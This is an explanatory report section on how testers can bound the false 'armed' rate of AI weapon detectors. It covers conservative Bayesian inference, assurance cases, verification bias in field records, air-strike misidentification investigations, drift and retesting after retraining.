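| Prior | Mean of the prior | Bound after 100 encounters, no errors | Bound after 1,000 encounters, 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
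| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The choice of prior hardly matters after 20 errors, but after an error-free trial the highest bound is more than five times the lowest. The last two priors both have a mean of 1%, but Beta(0.1, 9.9) gives a slightly better than even chance, before any testing, that the error rate is below one in 10,000. Someone who picked it because 1% seemed a reasonable average might not notice that assumption.

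In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) object that ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete probability curve for the failure rate. They argue that an engineer may have grounds for saying "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000", but hardly ever for specifying the whole curve. Choosing one anyway adds unjustified assumptions, which can decide the result when there are few or no failures.

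### Taking the worst prior that fits

*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets testers state only the beliefs they can defend, instead of a complete prior distribution. The method then uses the prior that gives the least favourable answer among all those that fit these beliefs. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues developed it for conventional safety-critical software, such as nuclear protection systems.

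Suppose testers have a confidence θ, before the trial, that the error rate is at most ε, and they want to show that it is at most p, a higher figure. If the system makes no errors in n encounters, the probability that its rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula assumes that a good system has an error rate of exactly ε, the highest rate that still counts as good. It assumes that a bad system's rate is just above p, because such a system is the hardest to detect.

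Zhao and colleagues apply this to the RAND calculation for automated cars, in which showing that cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers takes 275 million miles without a death. They suppose that the engineers aimed for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers and are 90% confident of having achieved it. The human rate is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a final probability of 95%, the odds have to rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which gives

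n = ln(19/9) ÷ (p − ε), or about 69 million miles.

With only 10% prior confidence, the cars would need 476 million miles, far more than in the RAND calculation.

The testers of a weapon detector want a 95% probability that its rate of false armed labels is at most 1%, and before testing they believe the rate is at most 0.1%. The same formula gives the following figures for this case.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1% | Error-free encounters needed |
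|---|---|
| 90% | 83 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 10% | 569 |

The fixed plan requires 299 encounters, and the Bayesian method requires fewer only if the prior confidence is above about 56%. The last row matches the earlier example in which only ten of 100 submitted systems were good. More than a third of the systems that passed in that example were bad, which is why the Bayesian method requires more encounters in that case.

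A single error greatly increases the number of encounters needed. Suppose the testers also assume that no detector has an error rate below 0.01%. With 90% prior confidence, they need 539 encounters if the system makes one error, compared with 83 if it makes none. A fixed plan that allows one error needs 473. The increase is so large because, under the worst prior for this result, a good system makes almost no errors, so one error is strong evidence that this system isn't good.

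Error-free trials also cannot support a claim stronger than the prior belief. If the testers say only that the rate is probably at most 0.1%, no number of encounters will let them claim 0.05%. The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst prior from a different question makes the answer too optimistic. A commander, for example, may prefer to know the chance that the next 1,000 unarmed people will pass without a false label. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst case for predictions of that kind.

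### What could justify confidence in a neural network?

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many earlier systems, built and checked in a similar way, turned out after long use to be free of dangerous faults. For cars, they also hope to rely heavily on a separate safety system, which could be as simple as a program that stops the car. Engineers can verify such a program by conventional methods. A weapon detector has no obvious equivalent, because no simple program can tell a hoe from a rifle. Engineers could verify a rule that prevents a drone from firing inside a marked area, but the rule would not protect a farmer outside it.

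Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, look for evidence in how developers build the network. They divide its error rate into the irreducible error, the extra error caused by the choice of network design, and the extra error caused by imperfect training. Good development work reduces the last two, but even perfect development would leave the irreducible error unchanged. Records of that work might therefore justify some confidence that the two extra errors are small. The researchers call this an initial idea. Current methods can sometimes prove that small changes to one image will not change its label, but the researchers say such proofs are not enough to support a claim about the whole system.

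Evidence that a network is not perfect is easier to find. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, which found persistent errors. Results like these can support a minimum error rate such as the 0.01% assumed above.

An earlier paper on the conservative method, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), says that how to justify strong enough prior beliefs for cars is an unsolved problem. A 1% limit for a weapon detector is much less demanding, but the published tests of weapon detectors described earlier do not report rates of false armed labels. Testers therefore have no public record on which to base 90% confidence.

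A force could build its own record. If 18 of its last 20 detectors turned out to have rates below 0.1% after the same checks, 90% would be a reasonable estimate. But because 20 detectors are a small sample, the true share of good ones could be as low as 72%. With a prior confidence of 72%, the trial would take about 220 encounters, somewhat fewer than the fixed plan requires.

### Assurance cases

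An *assurance case* puts in writing the judgements that a single figure for prior confidence does not show. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The researchers, several of them from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, propose that every programme defend the claim that its system will do its job within a defined scope without unacceptable risk.

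Under their framework, the programme begins by breaking this claim into smaller ones and deciding what evidence each needs. It then tests and improves the system until the responsible officials accept the case. After fielding, it monitors the system and reassesses it at regular intervals and after major changes. Part of a case for a camera that alerts a guard might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
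|---|---|---|
| The software labels at most 1% of unarmed people armed in each stratum | Range trial with withheld objects | Local people carry their tools differently from the role-players |
| The ground truth in the trial is correct | Independent log and close-up video | Someone logged a rifle as a shovel |
| The strata cover the place of use | Counts from local video | The count took place in winter, before people started carrying harvest tools |
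| Guards dismiss most of the remaining false labels | Joint trial of guards and software | Guards check less carefully once the system has passed its test |

The range trial directly supports only the first claim. Writing down the other claims forces someone to defend them and can reveal work that no team has done. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of security testers who look for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the system even though neither has tested whether a doctored image can fool it.

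More evidence does not always make a case stronger. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns against pooling evidence without checking whether it shares a common weakness. For example, if a test range had no fishing rods, a simulator built from its footage will have none either, so a good result in simulation adds nothing to the range trial's evidence about how the system classifies people carrying them.

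### Can the argument hide a missing number?

The framework does not set an acceptable level of performance or risk. A programme could therefore produce hundreds of pages on training data, cybersecurity and operator manuals, and get every official to sign, without stating how often the software labels unarmed people as armed. A long, orderly document may make that omission harder to notice.

Kapusta and colleagues deliberately leave the criteria open so that the process can suit many kinds of system. Each programme must decide how officials will judge the evidence, so officials can refuse a case that lacks an error bound, but the framework doesn't require them to. A buyer can fix this by requiring the case to state the error limits and the bounds that the trials support.

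A statistical bound can also mislead when no argument accompanies it. Suppose testers are 95% sure that the error rate on the test range is within the bound, 95% sure that the ground truth is correct and 90% sure that the range resembles the place of use. If the conclusion depends on all three, they can only be sure that it is at least 80% likely to be true. Reporting only the 95% for the error rate would leave out the other two sources of doubt, which together can account for most of the total.

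Researchers have developed methods for carrying such figures through a whole assurance case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as a way to support a claim about a failure rate. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) compare the work three methods require and note that the extra effort has discouraged people from using them. If a full calculation is too much work, a programme can still do the sum in the previous paragraph for its main claims.

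### Who gets checked in the field

Monitoring a system in use could provide much more evidence, since a camera in a busy market may record more unarmed people in a day than a range trial includes in a year. But it is hard to find out who was actually armed, because soldiers have a reason to search someone labelled armed and little reason to search anyone else. Medical researchers call the resulting distortion *verification bias*, which arises when doctors perform the definitive test mainly on patients whose first test was positive.

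The imaginary system at its middle threshold shows how large the distortion can be. It labels 925 of 10,000 people armed, 475 of them wrongly, and misses 50 of the 500 who are armed. Suppose soldiers search all 925 people labelled armed and a random 1% of the 9,075 labelled unarmed, or about 91 people. On average, those 91 would include 0.5 of the 50 armed people the system missed.

| Error | True rate | Rate among the people searched |
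|---|---|---|
| False armed labels | 5% | 84% |
| Missed weapons | 10% | 0.1% |

Because the soldiers chose the 91 people at random, analysts can correct the rates by counting each person 100 times. But a sample of 91 will usually contain either no missed weapons or one, so the corrected count will usually be 0 or 100 instead of 50. Searching 1,000 people labelled unarmed would find five or six missed weapons, but it would mean stopping many innocent people, and some of the searches would be dangerous. A second sensor closer to the crowd might find missed weapons with less harm.

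When the label leads to an attack, the records can instead understate the error rate. Suppose a weapon fires on all 925 people labelled armed, investigators later prove that 48 of them were unarmed, and the force records the rest as armed. The recorded rate of false armed labels would be about 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

Salako and Muhammad describe a related problem for cars. If a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, the log does not show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. The problem is worse for a strike, which can destroy the object that would have shown whether the person was armed.

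They also show that a log has to record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed danger. Some logs record only that the software failed. An analyst who applies the conservative method to such a log may think he is being cautious, but the result can be far too optimistic. In one of their examples, a system makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring confidence then takes about ten trillion further correct decisions if the analysis accounts for the type of error, roughly a thousand times as many as if it doesn't.

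A long run without errors is weaker evidence than it appears, because conditions may simply have stayed easy. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for some doubt about whether successive decisions are independent, confidence in the system rose at first as error-free decisions accumulated, then eventually fell. For example, a winter of error-free decisions on one street doesn't show how well the system will work there during the harvest.

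The Safety Pilot, an American road trial that Salako and Muhammad also describe, is a better model for a military log. Its vehicles recorded video and sensor data continuously, so analysts could look for missed alerts as well as false ones. A force could similarly keep the sensor data for a random sample of everyone its sensors record, along with the software version, the threshold and the viewing conditions.

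### What investigations of air strikes found

Military records of air strikes show how unreliable field data can be. Azmat Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's assessments of reported civilian casualties for the New York Times investigation *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021). According to New America's *The Civilian Casualty Files* (2021), the Times also visited more than 100 of the sites and analysed the assessments together, which officials admitted they had never done.

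The two sources differed widely on how often the military misidentified civilians as fighters. Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders* reports that the Pentagon's records gave misidentification a role in only 4% of cases involving civilian deaths. The Times attributed nearly a third of civilian deaths to it at the sites it visited. One figure counts cases and the other counts deaths, and the sites may not have been typical, so the official figure was not necessarily eight times too low. But the gap is too wide to treat that figure as a measurement of how often misidentification occurred.

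A weapon detector could make some of the same kinds of mistakes. WNYC's *Military Documents Show U.S. Airstrikes Have Led to Thousands of Civilian Deaths* quotes a case in which a man seemed to have a weapon on his left shoulder but had none. In another, a "heavy object" that someone was dragging into a building was a child. Khan told Democracy Now! (2021) that the most common reason for misidentification was confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. An "armed" label on the screen could create such a belief, so anyone who reviews a strike should judge the footage before seeing the label.

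Evidence gathered after a strike can suffer from the same bias. On 29 August 2021, an American drone in Kabul destroyed a car whose driver was carrying water containers that the military mistook for explosives. Officials first said there were "no indications" of harm to civilians, according to Common Dreams. The New York Times found that the strike had killed ten members of one family. A later investigation by US Central Command found that biases and assumptions contributed to the mistake, and that analysts saw possible civilian casualties within minutes. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, describes a strike on a vehicle after which officials took a second explosion as a sign of munitions, but later thought a propane or gas tank was more likely.

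In other cases, military reviewers never assessed who had died. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that reviewers dropped an inquiry into about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha because they could not find the place. The Times found it on Google Maps, spelled "Sihah". Records can also include strikes that another country carried out. The Intercept (2021) found that a Pentagon report had accepted responsibility for 11 past strikes, nine of which were by other countries.

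Like the Baghdad case, these investigations cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody counted the correct identifications. They covered strikes on buildings and vehicles as well as people. But they show that having no record of a system labeling unarmed people as armed is very poor evidence that it never does.

### Drift and retraining

A system's performance can change after it is fielded even if the software stays the same, because people change their clothes and tools with the season and opponents learn to hide their weapons. Engineers call this *drift*. The Pentagon's testing manual requires programmes to detect it and to be able to return to an earlier version. One warning sign is a jump in the share of people the system labels as armed, say from 9% to 15%. There could be more fighters, or the system could be mistaking more hoes for weapons, so someone has to check a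 sample before deciding what to do.

Results from the old conditions may still have some value. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an automated car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The method depends on a good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse, but a force moving from a desert range to a farming district at harvest has good reason to think they are worse.

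When the developer retrains the software, the amount of further testing needed depends on how sure the testers are that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much further testing a new version of a car needs after the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The table also applies their formula, with the assumptions above, to a weapon detector whose old version passed 83 encounters.

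| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Car: further miles without a death | Weapon detector: further error-free encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million | 24 |
| 80% | 170 million | 218 |

If the testers' belief in the new version is only 80%, it needs more testing than the old version did, because they had 90% confidence that the old one met its target. A belief of 99% would be hard to defend without testing the new version directly, since retraining can introduce new errors.

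Testers can do much of that testing without returning to the range. In a *regression test*, they run the new version on recordings of earlier encounters and check for errors that the old version did not make. The recordings must come from the withheld set, which the developer has not trained on. If the old version passed 2,995 live encounters without an error, the testers kept the raw sensor data from all of them, and the new version also makes no errors on those recordings, the result supports the same bound of 0.1%. If they kept data from only 1,000, the bound rises to 0.3%, and the other 1,995 live results do not lower it unless the testers can justify a belief about how the two versions compare.

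An updated system can have the same overall error rate as the old version but make different errors. Suppose both versions mislabel ten of 1,000 unarmed people, but the new one corrects six of the old errors and makes six new ones. If all six new errors involve people with crutches, testers should stage more encounters with crutches before accepting the update. They should also add new encounters to the withheld set after each round.

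According to ExecutiveGov, the September 2026 counter-drone memorandum described earlier directs approvers to reuse test results and bars the services from repeating a safety review unless a "material change" creates new risk. The memorandum does not cover software that classifies people. For such software, retraining should count as a material change even when the camera and the drone stay the same.

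Recordings cannot replace every live trial. A new camera produces different images, so old recordings no longer represent the software's input. Recordings also do not show how operators will react to a new software version's labels. If a drone flies closer whenever the software has low confidence in its label for a person, a new version with low confidence about different people would have sent the drone to places the recording does not show.
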